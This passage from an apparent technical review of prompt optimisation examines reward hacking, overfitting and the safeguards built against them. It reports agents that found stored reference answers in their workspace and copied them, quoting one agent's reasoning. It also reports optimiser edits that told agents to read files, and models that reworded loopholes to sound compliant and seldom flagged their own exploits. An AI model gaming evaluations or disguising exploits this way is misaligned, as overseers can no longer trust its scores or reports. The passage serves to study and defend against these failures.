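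It can also be hard to tell why a line is in the prompt. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) criticises GEPA for leaving no interpretable record of the reasons for its rewrites. With a defective starting prompt for the GSM8K mathematics problems, GEPA reduced accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. The paper's alternative, VISTA, records a labelled hypothesis about what is wrong before each rewrite, and reached 87.57% from the same start. VISTA also tests several hypotheses in parallel and sometimes restarts at random, so the labelling may not be what raised the accuracy. The labelled hypotheses would still let a reviewer check the stated reason for a change against the case that prompted it. In the tax example, a note that the old prompt "wrongly" flagged missing tax clauses might have led someone to the bad label.

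The claim that optimised prompts let reviewers see exploits holds up well for exploits that are obviously wrong, such as telling vulnerable people that their delusions are true, but it is much weaker for exploits that resemble good practice. Prompts are still a large improvement on weights, which reviewers can't read at all.

### Answers left in the workspace

Some exploits never involve the prompt. In Wahi's early tests, the task models were agents that could open files, and results from previous evaluations were still in their workspace. The agents listed the directory, found the expected answer for the current case in the stored results and repeated it. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string."

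These runs scored 100% on a suite of 47 commercial contract cases. With the stored files removed and no tools available, the same instructions scored 68.1%, or 32 of the 47 cases. On each of six suites, the runs with access to the answers scored 100%, while the runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

Cheating may not explain the whole gap, because the clean runs also removed tools that could have had honest uses. Wahi found that agents without tools could get stuck in loops when their prompts still included instructions to use them, which would lower a clean score. But the agents were certainly copying. Their recorded reasoning shows it, and they also passed a case whose reference answer was an authoring mistake that no honest analysis would produce.

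The agents learned this by finding the files during ordinary test runs, not from an optimiser. The remedy is to clear the workspace, because sanitising the prompt would have left the files where they were.

If agents can copy the answers, almost any prompt gets full marks, so the prompt optimiser has no basis for preferring a good one. By default, DSPy's version of GEPA would then skip reflection.

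An optimiser could also make the trick permanent by writing it into the prompt. Wahi's automatic checks blocked three proposed edits that told the agent to read files or run commands. Whether such an instruction is harmless depends on what the files contain. Wahi argues that it is misleading to describe a change as a short text edit if it gives a model access to files and its main effect is to expose an answer key.

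### What reinforcement learning finds and prompt search misses

In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. They suggest that some strategies are hard to express in words. GEPA also makes fewer, larger changes than reinforcement learning does.

Showing GEPA example outputs from a teacher model, already trained on the same task with reinforcement learning, closed part of the gap, even without the teacher's chain of thought. The sceptic-and-believer prompt tells the model to emulate an "Expert", so it may well come from a run with such examples. If so, GEPA described a strategy that reinforcement learning had already found. That is useful for explaining a trained model, but it is weaker evidence of what GEPA would discover by itself.

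Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared methods on a larger set of loopholes. They wrote 72 simulated environments, each with a set of rules and a score to maximise. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed later amendments to reopen old loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds.

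Qwen3-30B reads the rules and scoring criteria and writes a plan, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model works out which actions the plan involves, what they would lead to and how much they score. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule that closes it, and Qwen3-30B has to look for another.

One environment rewards an air traveller for getting to a destination as cheaply as possible. Reinforcement learning found a plan that includes "hidden city" ticketing, where the passenger books a longer journey and gets off at the stopover. Under this plan, the traveller takes only hand luggage, which makes it easier to skip a flight, and keeps frequent-flyer accounts away from such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten rule changes on Liu and colleagues' list.

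The table shows each method's recall, the percentage of known loopholes it found. All methods had the same rollout budget. Best-of-n wrote all its plans in one pass. Iterative prompting used the growing list of added rules but never changed the weights. EvoPrompt used a language model to combine and mutate a population of candidates.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
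|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations. It also had the highest precision there, with 90.85% of its strategies matching a known loophole, compared with 78.73% for EvoPrompt. An LLM judge rated EvoPrompt's strategies as less specific and less feasible, and Liu and colleagues think many relied on invented details.

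Reinforcement learning led only on the real regulations. It practically tied with EvoPrompt on the planted loopholes, and in the invented worlds both EvoPrompt and plain best-of-n found more than it did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the planted loopholes are soon exhausted, whereas real regulations have many interacting weaknesses, so a model can keep learning from them. In support of this, a model trained on the real regulations scored over 15 points higher on each of the other two sets than models trained directly on those sets. That figure is inflated because it comes from the best of several checkpoints.

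The recall figures have no error bars, and an LLM judge decided which strategies matched which loopholes. The judge agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs, so the matching is probably reliable enough to support the larger differences in recall. The comparison also leaves out GEPA, whose reflection model might do better than EvoPrompt's mutations. GEPA has often beaten reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, so these results don't establish that training always finds more loopholes than prompt optimisation.

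Biddulph and Carroll suggest using a prompt optimiser to look for flaws in a reward before training on it. Any exploit that appears in the prompt is worth fixing, but reinforcement learning may still find one even if none appears there, particularly when the reward has as many interacting rules as a real regulation.

Liu and colleagues strengthened the penalties by multiplying the negative terms in the score by as much as 20. This delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model eventually found. Although the strategies it found through reinforcement learning were in plain language, the model flagged only 37% of them as exploitative when asked to review them. In longer runs, later plans often reused an earlier exploit in wording that sounded more compliant with the new rules.

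## Small validation sets and apparent gains

Even a metric without exploitable flaws can mislead an optimiser that scores prompts on too few examples, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

### The best of twelve equal prompts

Susnjak used 59 papers for validation, and the starting prompt's accuracy on the much larger test set was about 0.79. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one, is

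√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.79 × 0.21 / 59 ) = 0.053

One paper is worth 0.017, so a score that is three papers too high or too low is nothing unusual.

Suppose an optimiser tries twelve prompts, all with a true accuracy of 0.79, and keeps the one with the top score. If the errors in their scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest score is on average 1.63 standard errors, or 0.086, above the true accuracy. The optimiser would report an accuracy of about 0.88 for a prompt no better than the other eleven. This apparent gain is much larger than Susnjak's best real gain in accuracy, which was about 0.01.

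The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidate prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The illusory gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so cutting it from 0.086 to 0.02 would take about 1,100 papers.

In a real search the figure is lower than 0.086, because every prompt faces the same 59 papers. If those papers happen to be easy, all the scores go up together, which doesn't help any one prompt to win. Only papers that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong can separate them. If any two prompts differ in this way on a share d of the papers, the winner's expected illusory gain is

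1.63 × √( d / 2n )

Prompts with independent errors would differ on 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or 33%, of the papers, which gives 0.086 again. Rewrites of the same prompt usually differ on fewer. The illusory gain is 0.047 if they differ on 10% of the papers and 0.021 if they differ on 2%.

### Reusing the same examples

Optimisers like GEPA also score each new round of prompts on the same validation examples. If a prompt wins because some of its wording happens to suit those examples, the prompts derived from it inherit that wording, and the next round of selection can add more wording that suits them. This can happen even if the reflection model never reads the validation examples, because every decision to keep or drop a prompt carries a little information about them into the search. Susnjak suspects that this kind of over-specialisation caused the fall in utility at the largest budget.

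Hu and Tang measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a set of selection examples. After 11 to 20 rounds, the selection score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13.6 points with 16 selection examples, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions, runs with 16 examples raised the selection score by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

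They found the same problem in GEPA's validation scores. These are GEPA's gains over a one-sentence starting prompt, in percentage points, with 16 validation examples. The task in TREC is to sort questions by the type of answer they need.

| Task | Gain on the validation set | Gain on 600 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation examples, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points, but GEPA's prompts were no better on held-out items than with 16 examples. Scoring a prompt on 256 examples takes 16 times as many evaluations, so GEPA could try far fewer prompts with the same budget. MIPROv2 chooses from a largely fixed list of instructions, and the larger set raised its held-out gain on TREC from 5.8 points to 11.4.

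Trying more prompts makes a search more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find one that scores well by luck. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) reports that on one logic task, choosing among five rewrites by validation score worked better than accepting every rewrite. Checking a single rewrite brought no significant improvement, so most of the benefit came from having more prompts to choose from. Stricter acceptance doesn't necessarily solve the problem of lucky scores. When Hu and Tang required a rewrite to pass a significance test on 16 examples, the loops lost 7 to 12 points of held-out gain on TREC because the test also blocked real improvements.

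### How much luck can produce

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated how large a gain luck alone would produce in four actual runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each validation example, they took the difference in score between the selected prompt and the starting prompt, then shifted these differences to average zero. They flipped the signs at random to simulate as many prompts with no real advantage as the optimiser had tried, kept the best one, and repeated this 20,000 times.

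Two of the runs used SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of instructions added to the prompt. Gains are in points on each run's own score.

| Run | Examples | Prompts tried | Validation gain | Median gain from luck | 95th percentile of luck | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
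| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Two runs each showed a validation gain of 6 points. In the first, the gain came from the best of 20 prompts scored on 50 examples. Luck could easily produce a gain that large, and it disappeared on the test set. The second run had only three prompts, scored on 100 examples, so 6 points was more than luck would usually produce, and most of the gain remained on the test set.

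A gain above such a threshold isn't guaranteed to carry over to the test set, and Giummarra and colleagues don't claim that it is. In a later run with Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on HotpotQA's selection set but lost 3.2 on the test set. They had no simulation for that run.

### Three campaigns on clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges notice when these notes leave something out. They built pairs of notes in which one version lacked a single fact from the consultation. Their main metric, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the incomplete note lower. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. They also counted false alarms on complete notes.

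The first of three GEPA campaigns to improve the judges' prompts used one pool of 22 consultations both to show the reflection model where prompts failed and to choose the winner. A prompt could win only if it flagged at most 10% of the 22 complete notes, and the winner flagged two of them, or 9.1%. On new data it flagged 21.9% of complete notes and 23.0% of notes with an omission, so it was useless as a detector. A prompt with a true false-alarm rate of 21.9% would flag two or fewer of 22 notes about 11% of the time. With 21 candidates in the search, it is not surprising that one met the limit by chance.

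The second campaign used the same 22 consultations and produced nothing usable. For the third, Fox and colleagues used 45 consultations for reflection, 20 for deciding which prompts to accept and 47 for a final test. They separately optimised two prompts, one that checks a list of facts against the note and one that judges the whole note at once. The table gives the gains in points of paired discrimination.

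| Prompt | 20 acceptance consultations | 47 held-out consultations | 95% interval, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checker | +5.2 | −2.3 | −7.4 to +2.7 |
| Whole-note judge | +7.3 | +0.4 | −12.6 to +13.3 |

The acceptance set had 48 pairs with an omission, so a gain of 5.2 points equals two and a half pairs. The new fact checker did better than the old one on eight pairs and worse on three, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). Its prompt had grown from 564 characters to 3,183, all of it sensible clinical advice, so nobody would have spotted the problem by reading it.

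The held-out results rule out a gain as large as the one on the acceptance set for the fact checker, but not for the whole-note judge, whose scores vary too much between runs. With its original prompt, that judge scored 0.622, 0.649 and 0.531 in three runs on the same 131 pairs. Variation in a model's answers adds to the noise from a small sample, and using more examples only partly averages it out if each prompt is run once.

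The campaigns also don't rule out a real improvement. GEPA scored every prompt with the judge's reasoning switched off. The first campaign's winning prompt tells the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one, which takes more room to reason than the judge had. With reasoning switched on, the same prompt's score on the held-out pairs rose from 0.546 to 0.669.

### A judge tuned on 15 repositories

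Wahi had a similar result when tuning the judge of software repositories. The tuned judge's ratings exactly matched the reference for 80% of a subset of 15 repositories. With the same prompt, it matched 51.9% of all 54. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Overfitting may not explain the whole gap. Engineers rated only those 15 cases and a model rated the other 39, so the judge may have learned something about the engineers' standards that the model's ratings don't reflect. Wahi also describes the subset as ten cases in one passage, so the sample size is uncertain.

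### Telling overfitting from reward hacking

Overfitting and reward hacking both raise a score more than they improve the work. Scoring the final prompt on fresh examples with the same metric distinguishes them. A gain that depended on particular examples will mostly disappear, while one that exploits a flaw in the metric will remain, as it did with APE's "No comment" answers. Detecting that kind of gain requires a different measure of quality.

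| Source of the gain | Fresh examples, same metric | Fresh examples, independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, or a fit to particular examples | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| A flaw in the metric | Remains | No gain, or a loss |
| Better work | Remains | Remains |

The clinical fact checker failed the first test. Wahi's preamble of approved phrases would probably pass that test, because the judge would also reward those phrases in explanations of new clauses. However, the preamble failed the second test. A prompt can also fail both.

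Held-out examples have to differ from those used in the search in the same way that future cases will. Fox and colleagues split their data by consultation because several notes can share one transcript, and dividing those notes between sets would have given the search information about the test set.

When a prompt's gain shrinks on fresh examples, the drop alone doesn't show the cause. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations, which LLM judges score from 0 to 1. The best prompts raised the score by 0.202 on 24 validation tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks. Nearly half of the text in these prompts was an answer key of training questions and their answers, so memorisation looks like the obvious explanation.

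The key does not explain the validation gain. The training and validation tasks had no topics in common, so the key should have been little use for validation, and even on the 24 training questions it covered, the gain was just 0.090. Lumer and colleagues conclude that choosing a winner on a few tasks with a noisy judge inflated the validation gain. As an independent check on 12 held-out tasks, they used a judge from another developer, which measured a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges. The improvement was therefore probably not just a quirk of the original judges, though 12 tasks is very few.

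### Gains that carry over

The same study is good evidence that prompt optimisers can generalise. Lumer and colleagues ran the optimisation three times and tested each result on 500 tasks about topics absent from the data GEPA used.

| Run | Validation gain | Held-out gain | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 76% |

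All three held-out gains are clearly above zero. The validation scores overstated the improvement by very different amounts, so applying the same discount to each would not have corrected them.

*P^2O* (2026), which uses GEPA on difficult mathematics problems, argues that leaked answers can't explain its gains either. Fewer than 300 of the 1,980 hard problems typically reached the reflection model, and GEPA kept a rewrite only if it also helped on 300 others. This is a reasonable argument against memorisation, but GEPA could still have kept rewrites that did well on those 300 by chance.

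Wahi reports a run on 100 contract cases in which the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. But the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. The run is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how large the real gain is.

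Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, used 134 held-out tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They divided an agent's prompt into four parts and optimised each part alone. Only optimising the part on how the agent checks and corrects its own actions made a significant difference, raising the success rate from 0.642 to 0.761 (p = 0.0046). Evolving the whole prompt as one text brought no gain.

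That gain of 0.119 is the best of four results on the same held-out tasks, so it probably slightly overstates the real improvement. When Nguyen and colleagues optimised the same part again with twice the budget, they gained 0.082, which was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The rules GEPA wrote are at least the kind that should transfer, such as opening a closed container before trying to take something out of it.

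Whether a gain carries over seems to depend a lot on the starting prompt. In Hu and Tang's loops, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites of a one-sentence TREC prompt improved held-out accuracy. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites across all the tasks were improvements, so most later apparent gains must have come from luck. When they started GEPA from its own best prompt, with 16 validation examples, the reported gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points respectively.

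This may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's benchmark gains on separate test sets, mostly starting from short, plain prompts. The clinical judges and Susnjak's screener already had detailed instructions. However, Lumer and colleagues started with two prompts of 679 and 390 words, and all three of their runs still found real improvements.

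## Building and testing a metric

Finding a flaw in a metric takes the least compute before the search, when most tests need only some arithmetic and no model calls.

### Setting the penalties

Reviewers can usually say how many irrelevant papers they would read in full to avoid missing one relevant one, but they rarely have an opinion about c, the partial credit for a false alarm. If their answer is 19, then c in Susnjak's scoring is 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95, and the threshold formula gives 5% as the minimum chance of relevance for including a paper.

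That value is right only if the labelled examples have the prevalence expected in use. Take 1,000 papers, of which 50 are relevant. Missing every relevant paper costs 50 × 19 = 950 units, and including every irrelevant one also costs 950. The aim therefore comes down to recall plus specificity, with equal weights. On Susnjak's labelled set, where 62% of the papers are relevant, c = 0.95 would give "include everything" a score of 0.98. To express the same preference there, a miss should cost only about 0.6 times as much as a false alarm, because relevant papers are so much more common in the set than in use. (This assumes that they are equally easy to recognise in both places.)

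Penalties set this way reflect only the downsides that somebody stated. Nobody has yet tested how closely an optimiser's prompts would follow these penalties.

### Scoring bad answers first

Before scoring real outputs, it helps to score some that nobody would want, such as the same label every time, an empty string, gibberish, or a copy of the input. If any of these scores well, the metric needs work.

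An earlier version of *Adaptive-GEPA* (2026), a variant of GEPA for mixed kinds of request, used a scoring rule for the privacy task PUPA that could reward empty outputs after an execution error. This mistake is easy to make, since an empty reply leaks nothing and would earn 0.5 under the formula in DSPy's tutorial. The paper leaves PUPA out of that version's reported results, but that doesn't remove its effect on the prompts, because the runs had already used PUPA's scores to choose them.

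The same test would have caught the default rating of 3 that rewarded a broken judge. It won't catch an exploit that nobody thinks to try. A tester can at least add approved phrases to wrong answers and check whether an LLM judge scores them higher.

### Fixing and publishing the metric

Susnjak recommends settling on the metric before the final run and publishing it with the prompt. Otherwise, a researcher can adjust c until a preferred prompt scores highest. Susnjak also prevented the optimiser from changing the inclusion criteria. If Wahi's tax rules had been in a protected part of the prompt, the optimiser could not have deleted them, but it could still have added an instruction to overlook missing tax clauses.

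A fixed metric can still be bad. Susnjak advises simplifying the metric if validation scores rise while test scores fall. This is sensible, but it uses the test set to make a design decision, so the final run needs fresh test examples.

### Weighted sums, floors and fronts

Susnjak's metric is a weighted sum, which trades misses against false alarms at a fixed rate. The alternatives are to set a minimum for one measure and maximise the other, or to collect prompts with different trade-offs and choose among them later. These three made-up prompts show how the approaches differ.

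| Prompt | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Strict | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The middle prompt never has the highest weighted sum of recall and precision, whatever the weights. It scores lower than the lenient prompt when recall has more than 60% of the weight, and lower than the strict prompt when recall has less than 64%. A rule that requires a recall of at least 0.90 and then maximises precision does select the middle prompt. All three prompts are on the Pareto front, because none is at least as good as another on both measures.

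*CAPO* (2026) expresses a floor in general form as maximising the task reward R(p) of a prompt p, subject to Cᵢ(p) ≤ τᵢ for every constraint i. Cᵢ measures something to be limited, such as the share of relevant papers missed, and τᵢ is the limit. For a recall of at least 0.95, the limit is 0.05. Each constraint can have its own examples, which matters for constraints such as safety, where harmful requests test one constraint and harmless requests test whether the model refuses too often.

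A floor on recall suits people who have a firm requirement but no set trade-off between recall and precision. However, a floor of 0.95 rejects a prompt with a recall of 0.949, and it may rule out every useful prompt. Average recall was below 0.95 at every budget Susnjak tried. A prompt that included everything would pass, but with a precision of 0.62.

Small samples make floors unreliable too. Susnjak's 59 validation papers include about 37 relevant ones, so a prompt can miss only one and still pass. A prompt with a true recall of 0.90 would pass about 10% of the time, and if an optimiser tried twelve such prompts with independent errors, at least one would pass 73% of the time. A prompt with a true recall of exactly 0.95 would fail more often than not. *CAPO* acknowledges that meeting all constraints on a sample does not guarantee meeting them in general.

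*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) chooses among up to 100 candidate prompts for summarising news. It allows a small margin on its brevity requirement, counting a prompt's usefulness as zero only if the prompt misses the requirement by more than a tenth. Its methods give promising prompts more of the evaluation budget. With a large enough budget, they recovered over 80% of the best acceptable prompt's usefulness, compared with 20% to 50% when every prompt got an equal share.

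Standard GEPA can't enforce a minimum recall during the search, because it scores one example at a time. A user could run it with a high penalty for misses, then choose from the kept prompts that meet the minimum, preferably measuring recall on new examples.

### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for a Pareto front between accuracy and prompt length, since a longer prompt makes every call more expensive. Each round starts with four prompts. For each one, the optimiser writes up to eight variants meant to be more accurate and four meant to be shorter. To avoid the expense of testing all 48, it gives each variant an optimistic score (its average so far plus an allowance for uncertainty) and tests the eight that look closest to the front, using an eighth of the validation examples. It then keeps four prompts spread out along the front. After eight rounds,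 the user chooses one.

An evaluation on six classification and reasoning benchmarks compared CRAFT with single-objective methods and with weighted sums that gave accuracy a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. GPT-5 both wrote and followed the prompts, and results were averaged over two runs. CRAFT had the best overall rank of the seven methods, 2.89, on a composite of accuracy, length and quality of the Pareto front.

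CRAFT's composite result is weaker than it sounds, because CRAFT came first on only two of the six benchmarks and a third of the composite measures the quality of the front, which the other methods weren't designed to improve. On BeaverTails, a test of classifying harmful content, CRAFT's best prompt scored 62.0 and its shortest acceptable prompt had 613 tokens. The weighted sum with 0.7 on accuracy scored 61.5, and its shortest acceptable prompt had 419 tokens. On GoEmotions, a test of recognising emotions, the weighted sum with equal weights scored 43.0, compared with 37.5 for CRAFT.

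The better argument for CRAFT is that no single weight worked everywhere. Equal weights did well on GoEmotions, but on a task about judging causes they left no prompt within 5% of the starting score. A front is therefore less risky for someone who doesn't know the right weight in advance.

Nobody seems to have tried this with recall and precision. It would probably be harder, because CRAFT can measure the length of every prompt exactly, whereas recall and precision have to be estimated. With 37 relevant papers, some prompts would reach the Pareto front by luck.

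### Moving the threshold afterwards

All of these approaches set the balance between misses and false alarms by choosing a prompt. If the model returns a probability instead of a label, the user can set that balance later by choosing a cut-off, and change it without searching for a new prompt.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studied how to choose the cut-off safely for System One models, which return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. The task was to discard irrelevant documents or allow harmless requests while limiting the false omission rate. This rate is the share of discarded documents that were relevant, or of allowed requests that were harmful. Messoudi and Mansar tested limits from 5% to 50% on 47 pairings of a scoring model with a dataset, for 282 settings in all.

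They tried three ways of choosing the cut-off. The naive way treats the scores as true probabilities and sets the cut-off equal to the limit. The empirical way picks the most useful cut-off that stays within the limit on a calibration sample. Learn Then Test goes through a list of cut-offs fixed in advance, accepts each one only if a statistical test supports it, and stops at the first failure. If K of the N cases below a cut-off are errors, the test calculates how likely K or fewer errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit.

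| Method | Settings with a measurable result | Share over the limit | Average excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

The naive method could fail badly. With a limit of 15%, one model allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, but 60.9% of everything it allowed was harmful. The empirical method exceeded the limit more often, though usually only slightly, for the same reason that a winning prompt's validation score is too high.

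Learn Then Test was much safer, but in 129 settings no cut-off passed the test, so the system had to keep every document or block every request. At a 5% limit, a cut-off passed in only 10 of 47 settings. Even with no errors, the test needs at least 45 cases below the cut-off to support a 5% limit with 90% confidence (ln(0.10) / ln(0.95), rounded up). The guarantee also no longer holds if the cases in use differ from the calibration sample.

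The false omission rate is a poor metric to limit in literature screening. If 5% of papers are relevant, a prompt that excludes every paper has a false omission rate of exactly 5%, so it meets a 5% limit while finding nothing. Messoudi and Mansar's datasets were 44% to 67% positive, so this problem didn't arise. For screening, it would be better to apply the same kind of test to recall, which counts misses among the relevant papers.

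Messoudi and Mansar did not optimise prompts, but a prompt optimiser could be made to favour good probabilities by scoring each answer as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that a paper is relevant and y is 1 if it is relevant and 0 otherwise. This score is highest on average when p is the true probability, and it gives one score per example, which is the form GEPA uses. However, a prompt may not be able to make a model state useful probabilities.

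### Checks on each edit

Once the search is running, the simplest safeguard is to keep the old prompt unless a new one scores higher. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) does this on the validation set to protect against destructive rewrites. If the metric is flawed, this check can still accept a worse prompt or reject a better one.

Wahi added checks that don't depend on the metric. Before a proposed edit reaches a reviewing model, a program rejects it if it adds more than one example or changes more than two instructions (five for an approved restructuring). The program also rejects edits that instruct the model to read files or run commands, and edits that break the prompt's structure or change its output format. The reviewing model can then reject any remaining edits that it judges won't generalise. Finally, the system reruns the training cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

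Over about fifty iterations on ten suites, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversions.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the model to use files or commands | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| Scoring rubric replaced by a placeholder | 1 |
| A planted case passed | 1 |

The reviewing model had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, probably from eight of nine cases to three. A model evidently can't predict an edit's effect by reading it, so rerunning the cases is essential.

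But the log doesn't show that the new checks improved the final prompts. GEPA's ordinary gate would also discard most edits that lower the score. The two rejections for too many examples happened because Wahi's instructions allowed the optimiser three examples when the program allowed one. The placeholder may have been caught by a human audit rather than a check. Above all, there was no run without the checks to compare against, and Wahi leaves a comparison with a control optimiser to a companion paper.

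The checks at least use very few tokens. In a run on 100 contract cases, diagnosing failures, writing edits and reviewing them took about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases took about 45 million. The checks rejected nothing in that run.

These checks have gaps too. A program that looks for known phrases about opening files will miss a new phrasing. When the reviewing model rejects an edit, the optimiser receives the objections and gets up to three attempts, so it may learn to pass the review instead of improving the edit.

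### Limits on copied examples

An example can overfit more easily than a rule, because the optimiser only has to copy a training case. Wahi's system requires new examples to replace names and dates with placeholders, reconstruct the pattern of a case without quoting it, and state the principle involved. The reviewing model also checks for runs of about ten or more words copied from a training case, though an ordinary program could do this more reliably.

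*No Loss, No Gain* reports that, on one language task, ProTeGi's first revision of the prompt added mostly general guidance and helped. Later revisions increasingly used wording tied to particular examples, and some lowered the score.

Specific values shouldn't be prohibited altogether, because a contract rule may need an exact maximum term. Wahi's test is whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the dataset. A 12-month limit from a company's policy passes, but the same limit fails if the optimiser inferred it from three cases that happened to exceed it. The two rules may be worded identically, so a text check can't distinguish them, and someone has to trace where the number came from.

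### Frozen held-out sets and planted cases

Wahi splits each suite into training and held-out cases once, before the search, and lets the optimiser see only the training cases. The system records the held-out pass rate after each iteration, but not which cases failed, and warns of overfitting if the training score rises while the held-out score doesn't. Most of the held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. Wahi regards such a score as a warning sign rather than a measurement.

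If someone uses the held-out score to decide when to stop or which prompt to keep, the held-out set has become a validation set, and the final result needs another, unused set. Even that set will not catch prompts that exploit the judge.

Planted cases target a different failure, in which the model gets access to the answers. Wahi modelled them on the faulty case that revealed the agents were copying stored answers. The reference answer for that case required the model to flag a full stop as a fatal violation. A model that hasn't seen the answers should not pass a planted case, so a pass triggers an investigation.

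In the follow-up framework paper, Wahi warns that a pass can also come from coincidence or a bug, and that a selective cheat could avoid the planted case. Planted cases should stay out of the quality score, or the optimiser will be rewarded for getting them "right". They should also stay out of the examples that the reflection model reads, since it could copy the absurd answer into the prompt. The evidence for planted cases is one real catch, which is encouraging given that each suite needs only one invented case.

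### Repeating the search

After the search, the optimised score should appear beside accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Susnjak's budgets of 2 and 6, for example, had almost the same utility but differed by three points in recall, a difference many reviewers would care about.

The search itself needs repeating with other values of c and other random seeds. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) reran plain GEPA with three seeds and found that test scores varied by several points. Some large drops that appeared with one seed, and could have been mistaken for the effect of a change to the algorithm, did not recur with two others. In *ESPO* (2026), the standard deviation of GEPA's test accuracy over three seeds averaged 1.81 points across seven benchmarks. On tasks picked for their high variance, *SEPO* (2026) found standard deviations for GEPA of up to 6.6 points.

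With a standard deviation of 1.81 points between runs, single runs of two equally good optimisers would differ by more than 2.5 points about a third of the time. Averaging five runs of each would cut the typical difference from about 2.6 points to 1.1. Many published comparisons of optimisers use single runs and report smaller differences than that.

### Why a panel of judges can share a blind spot

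A second judge can reveal that a prompt has exploited the first one, and a panel seems safer still. But several judges help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth only 1.4 judges.

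Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and its accuracy of 72.0% was about the same as its best member's 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

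Hossain and colleagues suggest that models make the same mistakes because their data and training are similar, though their experiments don't identify the cause. Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors much more independent. Mixing strong and weak models did, but on one of two datasets the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone.

Both studies used ordinary answers, and an optimiser makes the problem worse. If only one judge overrates a certain style, the other judges' scores limit how much a prompt can gain by using it. If all the judges overrate it, nothing in the panel's score corrects for this, and the search will favour the answers they all overrate, so unanimous approval is weak evidence that an answer is good.

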